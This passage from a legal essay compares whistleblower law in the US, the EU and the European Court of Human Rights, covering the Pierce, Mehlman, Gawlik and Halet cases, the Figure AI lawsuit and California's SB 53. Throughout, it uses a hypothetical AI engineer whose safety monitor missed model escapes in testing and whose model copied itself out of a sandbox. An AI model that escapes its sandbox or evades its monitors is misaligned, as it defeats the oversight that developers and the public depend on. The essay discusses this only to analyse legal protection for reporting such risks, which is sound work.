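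Standley also argued that losing the ability to detect nuclear explosions would endanger the public. The court considered the factors from *Chambers* here as well as the exclusion. The Board had accepted that a weaker detection system could affect public safety. But it found that he had not shown the harm was "more than a possibility occurring at an undefined point in the future", because he had not alleged any quantifiable harm or how likely it was. The court saw no error in this.

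The decision is weak authority because it is nonprecedential, meaning it does not bind later panels of judges, and because Standley, who had no lawyer, had not challenged the Board's findings about the danger. But the judges restated the rule from *Herman*, writing that a disclosure of a potential future danger is unprotected *if* the danger is not "substantial and specific". With that condition, the rule no longer conflicts with *Braga*.

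Standley lost at the same early stage where Johnston had won, when an employee needs only plausible allegations. He seems to have lost more because he gave too little detail than because his fear was about the future. He might have done better by explaining which explosions the remaining satellites would miss, from what date, and what could happen to people as a result. Even then, his argument would have had a difficulty that Braga's did not. A detector protects people only if something else goes wrong, so an employer can always call the loss of one speculative. The AI engineer who objects to a poor monitor can partly answer this objection, because the monitor has already missed escapes in testing.

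## Scientists and engineers who warned private companies

Chambers, Braga and Standley worked for the government and could rely on a federal statute. Most Americans in private companies work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for any reason or no reason unless a contract, a statute or a court-made exception forbids it. New Jersey's highest court has twice decided how far such exceptions protect a scientist who objects to the employer's product on safety grounds. It ruled against a physician in 1980 and for a toxicologist in 1998. In 2025 a robot safety engineer in California sued his former employer over a similar warning.

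### Saccharin in a children's medicine

Dr. Grace Pierce directed research on therapeutic drugs at Ortho Pharmaceutical. In the spring of 1975 she was the only medical doctor on a team developing loperamide, a liquid treatment for diarrhea in infants, children and elderly people. The proposed formula contained saccharin, a sweetener that some scientists suspected of causing cancer. The whole team agreed at first that the formula was unsuitable for the United States, although a similar one was on sale in Europe. A version with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months. By the end of March everyone except Pierce had decided to go ahead with the original formula, apparently because the marketing division had told them to.

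The next step was to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test the drug on people. Pierce objected in a memo, and in May she told her supervisor, Dr. Samuel Pasquale, that continuing to work on the drug would violate her Hippocratic oath. He took her off the project. In June she resigned, believing the company was demoting her. The trial judge had ruled for Ortho without a trial, so the appeal judges assumed in her favor that she had lost her job over the drug.

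In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), the Supreme Court of New Jersey created an exception to employment at will. An employee can sue if the dismissal is "contrary to a clear mandate of public policy". Judges may find such a mandate in legislation, regulations, court decisions and sometimes a professional code of ethics, but not in the employee's personal morals. The court held by six votes to one that Pierce's dismissal did not fall within the exception.

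The majority said the dispute "involved a difference in medical opinions", and Pierce's own evidence strongly supported this. When a lawyer asked whether, in her medical opinion, using the formula was unsafe, she answered, "No. I didn't know", and said that saccharin was controversial and a question of "potential harm". She accepted that Pasquale was entitled to his view, and her lawyer told the judges that she would not call experts to prove that the medicine was dangerous. She therefore argued that Ortho should not have gone ahead while doctors disagreed about whether the medicine might hurt children, but she did not claim that it would. The majority thought "chaos" would result if one doctor's conscience could decide whether research continued.

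The judges in Pierce's case cited a 1974 Pennsylvania case in which U.S. Steel had dismissed a salesman for telling managers that a new product was dangerous. The salesman lost partly because he was not qualified to make technical judgments. Pierce was plainly qualified, but to win she also needed a legal or professional rule that supported her judgment. The Hippocratic oath's promise to "never do harm to anyone" was too general to forbid laboratory work.

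The majority also relied on Ortho's need for FDA approval. Before giving the drops to a patient, the company had to send the agency its animal results and allow it 30 days to object. Pierce therefore "could not have harmed anyone by continuing to work on loperamide". The majority said the case would be "far different" if the FDA had refused permission and Ortho had insisted on testing the drug anyway.

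Justice Pashman argued in dissent that Pierce had never claimed a right to veto the research. She wanted to keep her job after objecting, and Ortho had carried on by giving the work to other people. This is his strongest point, because the "chaos" that worried the majority would follow only from a right to stop the research. He also doubted that the FDA was an adequate safeguard, since nobody knew whether Ortho would tell the agency that a safer formula might be months away. He asked whether Pierce should have waited until "the first infant was placed before her". The majority replied that harm did not have to be imminent, but that Pierce had not claimed it was unethical to prepare and file the application.

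Pashman thought that several codes of medical ethics, including the Declaration of Helsinki and the Nuremberg Code, could supply the mandate Pierce needed. The 1964 version of the Declaration required investigators to stop non-therapeutic research if "in his or their judgment" it might harm the participant. Such a rule gives legal weight to a professional's opinion, because the duty to stop depends on it. Pierce would have had to show that she had honestly and competently judged the risk unacceptable, but not that saccharin was dangerous. However, these codes governed experiments on people, which Ortho had not begun. Pashman wanted a trial on the question because Pierce could hardly have tailored her case to a rule the court had only just announced.

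He also mentioned, as the majority did not, undisputed evidence that the drops contained saccharin at 44 times the concentration the FDA then allowed in soft drinks. The comparison exaggerates the risk, because a child swallows much less medicine than soda. Still, Pierce could have used it to argue that the formula far exceeded a regulator's limit, which is a stronger claim than calling it controversial.

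### Benzene in Japanese gasoline

In 1986 New Jersey passed the Conscientious Employee Protection Act. It protects an employee who "objects to, or refuses to participate in" a practice that the employee reasonably believes is illegal, fraudulent or "incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy" on health, safety, welfare or the environment. The phrase "clear mandate of public policy" comes from *Pierce*, the 1980 decision about employees who lose their jobs for refusing to do something. The Act also covers employees who only object, forbids any retaliation, not just dismissal, and protects employees who are reasonably mistaken about what the employer is doing.

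Unlike the British and federal statutes, this part of the Act does not require the employee to disclose "information". A New Jersey court can therefore ask whether the expert's objection matches some public policy, without having to decide whether an opinion can be information.

Myron Mehlman was the oil company Mobil's director of toxicology and ran its environmental health laboratory in New Jersey. On September 27, 1989, he gave a talk in Tokyo to managers of Mobil's Japanese subsidiary about the health hazards of gasoline. One slide showed that regular gasoline in Japan contained 2.5% to 3.5% benzene, which can cause leukemia. According to Mehlman, the subsidiary's technical manager, Takashi Tsunemori, interrupted to say that the slide was wrong and that the company's own regular gasoline contained 5.7% or 5.8%. Mehlman said this was much too dangerous. Tsunemori answered that changing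 the refinery would cost several hundred million dollars, and Mehlman replied, "You reduce it or do not sell it."

Ten days later Mobil barred Mehlman from his laboratory, and in November it dismissed him, accusing him of using company staff and supplies to help his wife's publishing business. Mehlman admitted using some of Mobil's resources but said that an earlier supervisor had agreed to it. The managers responsible for the dismissal said they had not known about his remarks in Tokyo. A jury rejected the company's explanation and awarded him almost $7 million. The trial judge overturned the verdict on the whistleblower claim because he saw no clear mandate of public policy against selling the gasoline, but an appeals court restored it. In *Mehlman v. Mobil Oil Corporation* (1998), the Supreme Court of New Jersey agreed with the appeals court by four votes to two.

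The benzene content was a fact that Mehlman had just learned from Tsunemori. "Much too dangerous" was a technical opinion. "Reduce it or do not sell it" was a demand based on a value judgment, since a manager might have agreed about the danger and still thought the refinery too expensive to change. At trial, Mehlman added a forecast, saying he would expect "many thousands to be injured" at this level. Justice Stein, writing for the majority, asked whether the practice Mehlman had objected to was incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy, and did not test each statement separately.

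No Japanese law limited benzene in gasoline in 1989. Stein found the mandate mainly in a guideline of the Japanese Petroleum Association, a group of oil companies that included Mobil's subsidiary. The guideline, adopted in late 1987 or early 1988, limited benzene to less than 5%. Mobil's lawyer had told the trial judge that no member would break it, and Stein concluded that its practical effect was "essentially equivalent" to government regulation.

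Stein used health rules from both countries to show that the 5% limit was medically significant. An American consumer safety regulation required a "poison" label, with a skull and crossbones, on products containing 5% or more benzene. The American workplace safety agency had cut workers' permitted exposure from ten parts per million to one. Japan limited benzene in drinking water, and Mehlman said the gasoline would contaminate it, which no one disputed. None of these rules banned the gasoline. Mobil pointed out that the labeling rule excluded gasoline, and nothing suggested that either American rule applied in Japan.

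The judges could not easily have worked out for themselves how much benzene was too much, but the guideline let them evaluate Mehlman's opinion by comparing 5.7% with the 5% limit. The oil companies that agreed on that limit also had no reason to help Mehlman. They had to pay to remove benzene, so they were unlikely to agree on a stricter limit than they thought necessary.

Stein discussed a similar, earlier New Jersey case under the Act, in which a teacher complained about poor ventilation in a school's metal shop. The school board had adopted a state safety guide that required dependable ventilation, and the judges accepted the guide as the expression of public policy. The teacher did not have to show that he knew the guide's contents when he complained.

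Stein applied the same principle to Mehlman. An employee needs an objectively reasonable belief that a practice is illegal, fraudulent or harmful to the public, and there must be a "substantial likelihood" that the practice conflicts with a recognized source of public policy. The employee does not have to identify that source when objecting. Stein wrote that the Act's purpose was "not to make lawyers out of conscientious employees". An objection can therefore be as blunt as Mehlman's, as long as the employee's lawyer can later find the standard the employee was applying.

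### The objection to a private standard

Justice O'Hern, dissenting, compared Mehlman to Pierce. He thought Mehlman might well have been right about benzene, but that in 1989 no clear public policy forbade the conduct he objected to. At most, O'Hern wrote, there had been "an emerging public policy". He argued that an agreement among oil companies could show Mobil's policy, but not the public policy of New Jersey, the United States or Japan. Gasoline in the United States had contained up to 5% benzene until the early 1990s, and the stricter limits that the majority mentioned came later.

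O'Hern was right that judges should not use later laws to decide what was clear in 1989. But the guideline was already in force when Mehlman spoke, and so were the labeling and workplace rules. O'Hern's stronger objection is that a private guideline does not become public policy just because companies follow it. Stein tried to answer this by saying that Mobil's promise to obey the guideline was not enough by itself, but counted because it also reflected a scientific consensus that nobody in the case had disputed.

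This answer limits how far *Mehlman* can help other experts. Mobil argued that its gasoline contained less than 5% benzene and that it had dismissed Mehlman for misconduct, but not that gasoline with more benzene was safe. If it had called toxicologists to say so, the case would have looked more like *Pierce*. Stein quoted a 1996 decision under which a "controversial" or "unsettled" policy is not a clear mandate, and described the Act as protecting objections to conduct that employees reasonably believe to be unlawful or "indisputably dangerous". Experts still dispute many of the dangers that employees of AI companies warn about.

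Unfortunately, the decision may also lead lawyers to advise companies to keep their commitments vague, since employees may be able to use an industry guideline against them. In the Japanese case, the guideline helped Mehlman because it contained a number, whereas a promise to keep benzene at a responsible level would not have helped him.

### Force tests on a humanoid robot

Robert Gruendel joined Figure AI, a California company that builds humanoid robots, in the fall of 2024 as its principal robotic safety engineer. The company fired him on September 2, 2025. He sued it in the federal court for Northern California on November 21, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

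Gruendel's complaint gives only his side. Most of the statements below come from Gizmodo's account of it, *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, and the one about the kick comes from the blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025).

| What Gruendel alleges | Kind of statement |
|---|---|
| In an impact test in July 2025, the robot hit with about twenty times the force at which people feel pain | Measurement, compared with a threshold |
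| This was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull | Calculation from the measurement |
| A malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, cut a gash a quarter of an inch deep in its steel door and narrowly missed an employee | Observed event |
| A robot came within two feet of kicking a person in the head | Observed event |
| The company had no system for recording near misses | Fact |
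| The robot could cause "severe permanent injury" (message to the chief executive) | Technical opinion that implies a forecast |
| The company must act immediately to keep staff away from the robots (warning to the chief engineer) | Recommendation that implies a value judgment |
| Cutting back a safety plan after showing it to investors "could be interpreted as fraudulent" | Legal opinion |

The impact test shows how badly the robot could hurt someone, but not how often it would hit anyone. The two near misses suggest that its movements were unpredictable enough for an accident to be a real possibility. Together they support the prediction of severe injury much better than either would alone. Gruendel's calculation depends on a threshold for skull fracture, which Figure could challenge because skulls vary and a padded hand might do less damage than a hard one delivering the same force.

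He does not appear to have said when an injury would happen or how likely it was, which might have been a weakness under the federal cases. But he was warning about employees who, he says, already stood close to the robots without proper barriers, training or reliable emergency stops. If that is true, the company was already endangering them, and the only uncertainty was whether somebody would get hurt.

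Gruendel makes three legal claims, according to *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025) by the French law firm DDG. The first relies on section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, which protects employees who disclose information they reasonably believe shows a violation of law. The second relies on section 98.6, which forbids retaliation for complaints about working conditions. The third is for wrongful termination in violation of public policy and rests on the same kind of court-made exception as in *Pierce*. DDG identifies the public interests behind this third claim as workplace safety and the prevention of serious physical harm. California's separate whistleblower rules for frontier AI developers took effect in January 2026, after he lost his job.

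Gruendel has to connect the robot's strength to a duty that Figure owed, because being strong enough to break a skull does not in itself violate the law. For employees, the obvious duty is to keep the workplace safe. New Jersey's courts have treated such a duty as specific enough to support a claim. *Mehlman* cites a case in which a state law requiring a safe place of employment supported the claim of a worker who allegedly lost his job for reporting exposure to chlorine gas.

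His warnings about future customers are harder to connect to an existing duty. Figure wanted to put its robots in people's homes, and he says that he wrote a plan for doing so safely and that the chief executive ignored it. The company could argue, as Ortho did, that the robots might still change before they reached customers.

A published standard for robots would strengthen both warnings. One candidate is ISO/TS 15066, a voluntary specification that limits the force and pressure industrial robots may exert on people working alongside them, based partly on when contact becomes painful. If Gruendel took his pain threshold from it, his test result would resemble Mehlman's comparison of 5.7% with a 5% limit. A standard could similarly support his warning about the emergency stop, because he alleges that Figure abandoned plans to have it certified. He also alleges that the chief executive and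 chief engineer told him they disliked written product requirements. Without such requirements, a safety engineer has fewer rules to cite when objecting.

A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and that his allegations were "falsehoods" it would discredit in court. Gruendel says that the company cited a change in business direction when it dismissed him, and that he had received a good review and a $10,000 raise a day after the impact test. Section 98.6 may help him because, as DDG explains, a court presumes retaliation when an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a protected complaint, although the employer can rebut the presumption. Gruendel may also avoid Anastasiou's difficulty in showing that the managers responsible knew of the warnings, because he says he sent his directly to the people who ran the company.

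As of late 2026, no court appears to have published a ruling on whether Gruendel's account is true or his warnings were protected. Another Californian engineer, Devin Kim, has brought a less specific claim. He alleges that Elon Musk's company xAI fired him for complaining that it did not prioritize safety while developing its chatbot Grok, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). A complaint about priorities is close to a policy disagreement, so Kim's case may depend on what specific dangers he described to his supervisors.

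### Why Pierce lost and Mehlman won

| | Pierce | Mehlman | Gruendel, as he alleges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Court-made exception | Whistleblower statute of 1986 | California Labor Code and a court-made exception |
| Outside standard | Hippocratic oath | Industry limit of 5%, supported by health rules | Duty to keep the workplace safe, perhaps a robot standard |
| Measured evidence | None that she used to prove danger | Benzene content of 5.7% or 5.8% | Force in an impact test |
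| Approval still needed before anyone was exposed | Yes, from the FDA | No | No, for staff already near the robots |
| Result | Lost | Won | No reported ruling |

Pierce probably would not have won on the 1986 statute alone. It would have protected her memo as an objection without requiring her to cite the right code of ethics at the time. But the judges would still have had to find a clear mandate of public policy, and she had testified that the safety of saccharin was an open question.

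The outside standard made more difference, although Mehlman also needed the measurement to know that the gasoline exceeded the 5% limit. Without that limit, "5.7%" would have meant little to a judge. Comparing a measurement with a fixed limit is somewhat arbitrary, however. Tsunemori admitted that the subsidiary's gasoline averaged 4.9% benzene in the last two months of 1989. If he had given that figure in Tokyo, Mehlman would have been criticizing a product that met the guideline but was only slightly less dangerous.

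Ortho's need for regulatory approval counted heavily against Pierce, probably more than it should have. A regulator can judge only what it knows, and it may learn of a safer alternative because an employee objected before the company applied. An employer that needs no approval cannot defend itself by pointing to a regulator's review. Mehlman testified that, according to Tsunemori, Mobil's subsidiary did not even have to tell Japanese regulators how much benzene its gasoline contained. An AI company that can release a model without approval is in the same position as Mobil.

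The AI engineer with the failing monitor has a measurement, 4 escapes in 50 runs, but no accepted limit to compare it with. Weyers, the engineer in Tshwane, could point to his professional council's advice. The AI company may have published its own limit, such as a promise not to release a model that escapes in more than 1% of tests. That would be much better than nothing, but it would be more like an internal Mobil policy than the Japanese guideline, because only one company would have accepted it. A limit that several developers had adopted and independent researchers supported would be closer to what persuaded the court in *Mehlman*, but the first person to notice a new danger will usually have to speak before anyone has agreed on one.

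## Suspicions and value judgments in European law

Mehlman won because an industry limit supported his opinion about benzene. The European Union's main whistleblower law also depends on existing rules, since it protects only reports about breaches of EU law. However, it explicitly counts a suspicion as information. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU body, has its own rule for opinions that nobody can prove.

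### A suspicion counts as information

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* sets minimum standards that every member state must write into its own law. Article 5 defines the content of a report as "information, including reasonable suspicions, about actual or potential breaches" that occurred or "are very likely to occur". Judges applying this definition do not have to ask whether an allegation can be information, a question British tribunals dealt with for years after *Geduld*. The Directive also treats conduct as a breach if it defeats the purpose of a rule. A company might do this by running a compulsory safety test that it had designed to find nothing.

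Under the Directive's definition, a reasonable suspicion is enough if the breach may already have happened. If it has not happened yet, the employee must have grounds to think it very likely. The Directive gives no percentage, but an employee who sees a 60% chance that the company will break a rule next month might well fail this test. A 60% chance would be enough under the British test, which *Kraus* interpreted as more probable than not. Member states may give whistleblowers more protection than the Directive requires.

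The recitals of the EU Whistleblower Directive, the introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret it, indicate how little evidence a person needs to be protected. The European Court of Human Rights quoted several of them in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), a case about leaked tax documents. Recital 43 extends protection to people who "do not provide positive evidence but raise reasonable concerns or suspicions", but excludes "unsubstantiated rumours and hearsay". An engineer who hears at lunch that a colleague deleted the results of a failed safety test has heard a rumor. If the engineer then finds that the folder for those results is empty, there is some basis for a suspicion. The word "unsubstantiated" would add little if all hearsay were excluded, so hearsay probably remains usable when something supports it, as the South African judges held in *Radebe*.

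Recital 43 also excludes information that is already fully public. This could matter for an employee who bases a forecast about AI entirely on published research. Such an employee should add whatever they know from inside the company.

Article 6 requires reasonable grounds to believe that the information "was true at the time of reporting". South African law has a similar condition, and under both it is unclear how a suspicion or a forecast can be true. The most sensible reading is that the employee must reasonably believe the underlying facts and reasonably think they point to a breach. Recital 32 supports this reading because it bases protection on the information available to the employee when they reported, and covers honest mistakes. It also makes motive irrelevant.

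### A forecast as evidence of a breach of the AI Act

A one-sentence provision of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The European Commission has said that this protection covers only reports made from August 2, 2026 onwards, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. People who reported earlier had to rely on other areas of EU law, such as product safety or data protection. Also on August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained formal powers to investigate developers of general-purpose models and enforce their duties, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains.

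Unlike the British and federal statutes, the Directive does not list danger as something an employee may report in its own right. An employee of an AI company who predicts a disaster must therefore connect it to a breach. The AI Act makes this easier because it obliges developers of the most advanced models to assess the risks and take measures to reduce them, as Blueprint for Free Speech notes in *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI*. This duty covers *systemic risks*, roughly the large-scale harms that such models could cause.

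Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that criminals will use a new model to shut down a hospital network within a year. The attack is not "very likely", or even likely. But the evaluator also knows that the company completed its risk assessment without testing how well the model can hack. The suspected breach is the inadequate assessment, which has already happened, so the probability of the attack does not have to reach any threshold. The forecast is evidence that the company left out a serious risk. Without it, skipping the test might look like a reasonable decision to ignore a trivial risk. Anastasiou's 30% estimate was similarly evidence that executives had already misled investors.

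The forecast alone would be weaker, because it suggests that a risk exists but not that the company ignored it. The evaluator needs at least one fact about what the company did, such as the contents of its assessment or a refusal to fix a known fault.

A breach is harder to show if the company tested the model's hacking ability, considered the 5% estimate and decided that its safeguards were good enough. The evaluator may still reasonably suspect a breach, but only if the AI Act requires more than the company did. Enforcement is four months old, so there is little guidance on how far a developer must reduce a risk. Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office prefers to start with a "technical compliance dialogue" with the developer. If those discussions stay private, employees will learn little from them about what the Act requires.

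It is also unclear whether risks arising solely from a company's internal use of a model would qualify, according to Koivula and Koch in a guide published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The AI Act also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A company might try to claim this exemption for a model that only its own researchers use, though it could not easily do so for one it plans to sell.

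Employees may report to an authority without telling their employer first. The Directive gives employees who report to an EU body the same protection as those who report to a national authority. The AI Office, which is an EU body, accepts anonymous reports through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. If an employee is punished after reporting, the employer has to prove that the report was not the reason. But an employee who sues a private company relies on the national version of the Directive, and Koivula and Koch warn that some countries' versions are incomplete and that other countries may be slow to add the AI Act.

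They advise employees to focus on "factual information rather than opinions or interpretations" and to identify the rule they think the company is breaking. This is good advice about emphasis, but an employee who left out every interpretation could end up like Capeling, whose report about missing contracts did not explain why their absence endangered patients. The evaluator should report the missing test and explain why its absence matters.

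### Opinions that nobody can prove

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints against the 46 states that belong to the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 10 of the Convention protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to hold opinions and to impart "information and ideas". It therefore covers opinions even when they don't count as information. The judges ask whether the state had good enough reasons to punish the speaker, or to let an employer do so.

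The court drew its distinction between facts and value judgments in 1986, in the case of the journalist Peter Lingens, who had accused Austria's chancellor of the "basest opportunism". Austrian courts fined him because he could not prove it. The Strasbourg judges held that nobody could meet this demand, because value judgments, unlike facts, cannot be proved true. Later judgments added that a state may still punish a value judgment that lacks a sufficient factual basis. Lingens had such a basis, since nobody disputed the events he was commenting on. Under the same rule, an engineer who calls a release "reckless" would not have to prove it but would have to point to facts that could lead someone to that view.

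Technical opinions do not fit neatly into either category. A diagnosis is right or wrong, so it is not a value judgment. But the doctor who makes it may be unable to prove it, and competent colleagues may disagree. Two cases brought by hospital doctors suggest how the court handles such opinions.

### Seven patients in Ruda Śląska

Bożena Sosinowska, a lung specialist at a hospital in Ruda Śląska, Poland, thought the chief physician of her ward was making mistakes. In September 2004 she wrote to the regional consultant for lung diseases, describing what she considered errors in the diagnosis and treatment of seven patients. She added that the chief physician lacked the skills to run the ward. The hospital dismissed her. A labor court found the dismissal unlawful and called her a very good specialist. It also noted that the law on the medical profession expressly recommended asking another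 specialist for advice, as she had done.

The medical profession's courts took the opposite view. In 2007 a regional medical court reprimanded Sosinowska, partly for criticizing her superior in front of the staff and for telling other doctors about decisions she thought were wrong. The code of medical ethics required doctors to be especially cautious in judging colleagues and not to discredit them publicly. Her appeal failed.

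The European Court of Human Rights held unanimously in *Sosinowska v. Poland* (2011) that the reprimand violated Sosinowska's freedom of expression, and awarded her €3,000 in damages. She had referred to "concrete cases" and explained in detail what she thought had gone wrong in each. The judges described her opinion as "a critical assessment, from a medical point of view", and therefore a matter of public interest. The medical courts had treated criticism of a colleague as an offense in itself, without seriously examining whether her criticisms were true or justified, or whether she had made them in good faith.

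The Polish government argued that Sosinowska's views were not objective because of her long conflict with her superior. The judges disagreed, because she had criticized medical decisions, not the chief physician's character. This helps whistleblowers, since repeatedly telling a manager that they are wrong often leads to conflict.

The judgment does not establish that she was right about the seven patients. The judges never used the term "value judgment", but they treated her opinion much like one. They looked for specific facts behind it and did not ask her to prove it. After this case, an employer that punishes an expert without considering the evidence is in a weak position. The result may be different if someone examines the evidence and finds the opinion baseless.

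### Ten deaths in Liechtenstein

Lothar Gawlik was deputy chief physician for internal medicine at Liechtenstein's only public hospital. In September 2014, after a colleague mentioned an unusual rise in deaths, he searched the hospital's electronic records. He concluded that his superior, Dr H., had killed four patients with morphine. He told the head of a parliamentary committee the same day and filed a criminal complaint two days later. He soon added six more patients to his allegations.

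| What Gawlik reported or feared | Kind of statement | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Patients had died soon after starting morphine | Fact | Electronic records |
| There was no sign that the morphine was for pain | Fact about the electronic records, which he knew were incomplete | Electronic records |
| Dr H. had practiced active euthanasia | Inference about what a doctor did and why | The two statements above, the drugs given, and vague labels such as "supportive therapy" |
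| It might happen again | Forecast | The inference about Dr H. |

The paper files contained the complete medical information. An internal review, a Swiss expert chosen by the hospital and an Austrian expert chosen by the investigating judge all drew on them. All three concluded that the treatment was justified, and the two outside experts added that it had not caused the deaths. The patients had been near the end of their lives and had needed morphine for pain or difficulty breathing. The hospital dismissed Gawlik without notice in October.

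The European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously against him in *Gawlik v. Liechtenstein* (2021). It accepted that he had believed his accusation, that he had no improper motive, and that the matter was of considerable public interest. It did not expect him to have complained to Dr H. first. He lost because he had not done enough to check a very serious accusation. He knew that the electronic records were incomplete, and as deputy chief physician he could have opened the paper files at any time. The judges recognized that he must have thought the matter urgent, but reading the files would not have taken long.

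Liechtenstein's Constitutional Court had called his suspicions "comprehensible" based on the electronic records alone, but he lost because he had ignored better evidence that he could easily have checked. The American test similarly treats employees as knowing facts they could easily have found out.

Gawlik objected that his employer would have noticed him going through the paper files. He also doubted that the files would have clearly refuted his suspicion. The hospital and the investigating judge had both needed outside experts to interpret them, and one of those experts had found the documentation inadequate. In *Abgelehnt*, the German association Whistleblower-Netzwerk said it was unreasonable for the judgment to place a duty to investigate on him. These are fair objections to the claim that he would have recognized his error "immediately", but they do not justify a senior doctor accusing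 a named colleague of killing patients before opening files he was entitled to read. The ruling would be much harder to defend if the court applied it to a nurse who had no access to the files.

### Why she won and he lost

Sosinowska's dispute with her superior was mainly about how to judge medical cases whose details she knew. She took it to a specialist who could tell her whether she was mistaken. Gawlik was missing facts, and he went to a prosecutor before asking a specialist. If he had read the paper files and then misjudged how much morphine the patients needed, his case would have looked more like hers.

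The national courts also handled the cases differently. The Liechtenstein courts relied on two expert reports and applied the Strasbourg court's criteria, whereas the Polish medical courts hardly considered the substance of Sosinowska's criticism. The severity of the penalties cannot explain the results, since Sosinowska won after receiving only a reprimand, while Gawlik lost even though he had been dismissed.

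In *Gawlik* the judges agreed that the doctor's information "did not have a sufficient factual basis". They normally use that phrase for value judgments, but here they applied it to a claim that experts could test and had found to be false. A court can thus give an expert's inference the tolerance it gives an opinion or the scrutiny it gives a factual allegation, depending on what the inference is about. An AI researcher who argues that a company's safety tests are too easy is in a position like Sosinowska's. One who concludes from an empty folder that the company destroyed a failed result is closer to Gawlik, and should find out whether someone moved the files.

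The Directive contains no separate duty to verify, so it might protect that second researcher where the Strasbourg court would not. It would still require reasonable grounds in light of the information available, and an employer would argue that the available information includes files the researcher chose not to open.

### Checking a claim about the future

Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg. He gave a journalist fourteen tax returns of multinational companies and two covering letters, and a court fined him for it. In 2023 the Grand Chamber, the Strasbourg court's largest panel, found that the fine violated his freedom of expression. According to eucrim's *ECtHR*, the Grand Chamber held that the public interest in the disclosure outweighed all the harm it caused.

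The judges used the case to restate their criteria for whistleblowers. An employee must check, "to the extent permitted by the circumstances", whether the information is accurate and reliable, but does not have to prove it when reporting. If the employee has diligently checked it as far as possible, a state cannot refuse protection solely because it later turns out to be wrong. Someone who relies on a mere rumor with no evidence has not acted in good faith. Nobody disputed that Halet's documents were genuine, so the judges did not have to apply these rules to a mistaken claim, and *Gawlik* remains the better guide to how demanding the rules can be.

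The criteria suit documents, which are already genuine or forged when someone discloses them. Nobody can verify at that point that a forecast will come true. If accuracy required that, no forecast could qualify, and the words "to the extent permitted by the circumstances" would have no effect. The duty to verify should apply to the evidence and reasoning behind the forecast. An AI researcher could check the complete test logs, look for errors in the calculation and ask whether the company had already fixed the fault. "Reliable" is a more useful standard for forecasts than "accurate", because a careful estimate of a 30% chance can be reliable even if the event never happens.

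A 2014 recommendation by the Council of Europe, the organization to which the court belongs, supports this reading. Under it, employees who had reasonable grounds would keep their protection even if "the perceived threat to the public interest has not materialised". The recommendation does not bind states, but the judges in *Gawlik* cited it as consistent with their approach.

An accurate disclosure can still go unprotected if the judges decide that its harm outweighs its value. In *Halet* they gave most weight to information about unlawful acts, less to information about lawful but "reprehensible" conduct, and least to matters that merely cause controversy about whether the public is being harmed. They described this last group mainly in terms of public authorities. A forecast about a private company's lawful product therefore needs evidence that the company is behaving badly, for instance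 by ignoring its own test results. The judges also count harm to the public as well as to the employer. An engineer who published full instructions for making a model escape would support a forecast that it could escape, but might also help someone make it happen.

PwC's tax work was legal and part of its normal business, so the judges saw no point in requiring Halet to complain to his managers first and accepted that he could go straight to the press. An employee of an AI company who thinks a lawful release is too dangerous could make the same argument, but it would be less convincing if the company had a safety team with the power to delay the release. The Directive separately requires an employee who goes public without reporting first to have reasonable grounds to believe either that a breach "may constitute an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", for example because the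 damage could be irreversible, or that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or achieve little. A forecast of harm can satisfy "may" more easily than "very likely", but the employee must still identify a breach that has happened or very likely will.

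## Protection for reporting AI dangers in the United States

An employee who relies on the EU Directive must link the danger to a breach of EU law. New York and California protect some warnings of danger even when nobody has broken a law. New York's protection covers private employees in general, while California's covers only certain staff at AI companies and only dangers that could become catastrophic. A bill before Congress would protect people who report that a company has failed to respond to a danger.

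### California's forecast inside a forecast

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on September 29, 2025. Its whistleblower protections took effect on January 1, 2026, according to CalMatters (2025). The full text is in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025). The Act applies to *frontier developers*, companies that have trained or started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. LawAI, a legal think tank, reports in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026.

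A frontier developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for disclosing information to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows a violation of the Act's transparency rules, or that the company's work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety because of a "catastrophic risk".

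A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the company's work on a model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. It must come about in one of three ways. The model could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user.

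The employee therefore needs to predict both that the model may contribute to a disaster of this size and that this possibility endangers the public. A court might decide that the second prediction adds nothing, since a risk of mass death is already a danger in ordinary English, and that an employee who reasonably identifies a catastrophic risk has done enough. Or it might borrow the federal test, under which a danger is specific only if the harm is likely enough and soon enough. The first reading seems better, because courts must construe the Act liberally and the definition of catastrophic risk is already strict. But judges usually try to give every word some effect, and "specific" could exclude a general fear that advanced AI will kill people.

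The Act does not use the word "likely", which has caused much trouble in Britain, or the Directive's phrase "very likely". A foreseeable and material risk can be well below 50%.

### What the AI engineer would have to show

The AI engineer whose model copied itself out of the sandbox has some of what the Act requires.

| Requirement | What the engineer's message provides |
|---|---|
| The employer is a frontier developer | Depends on the computing power used in training |
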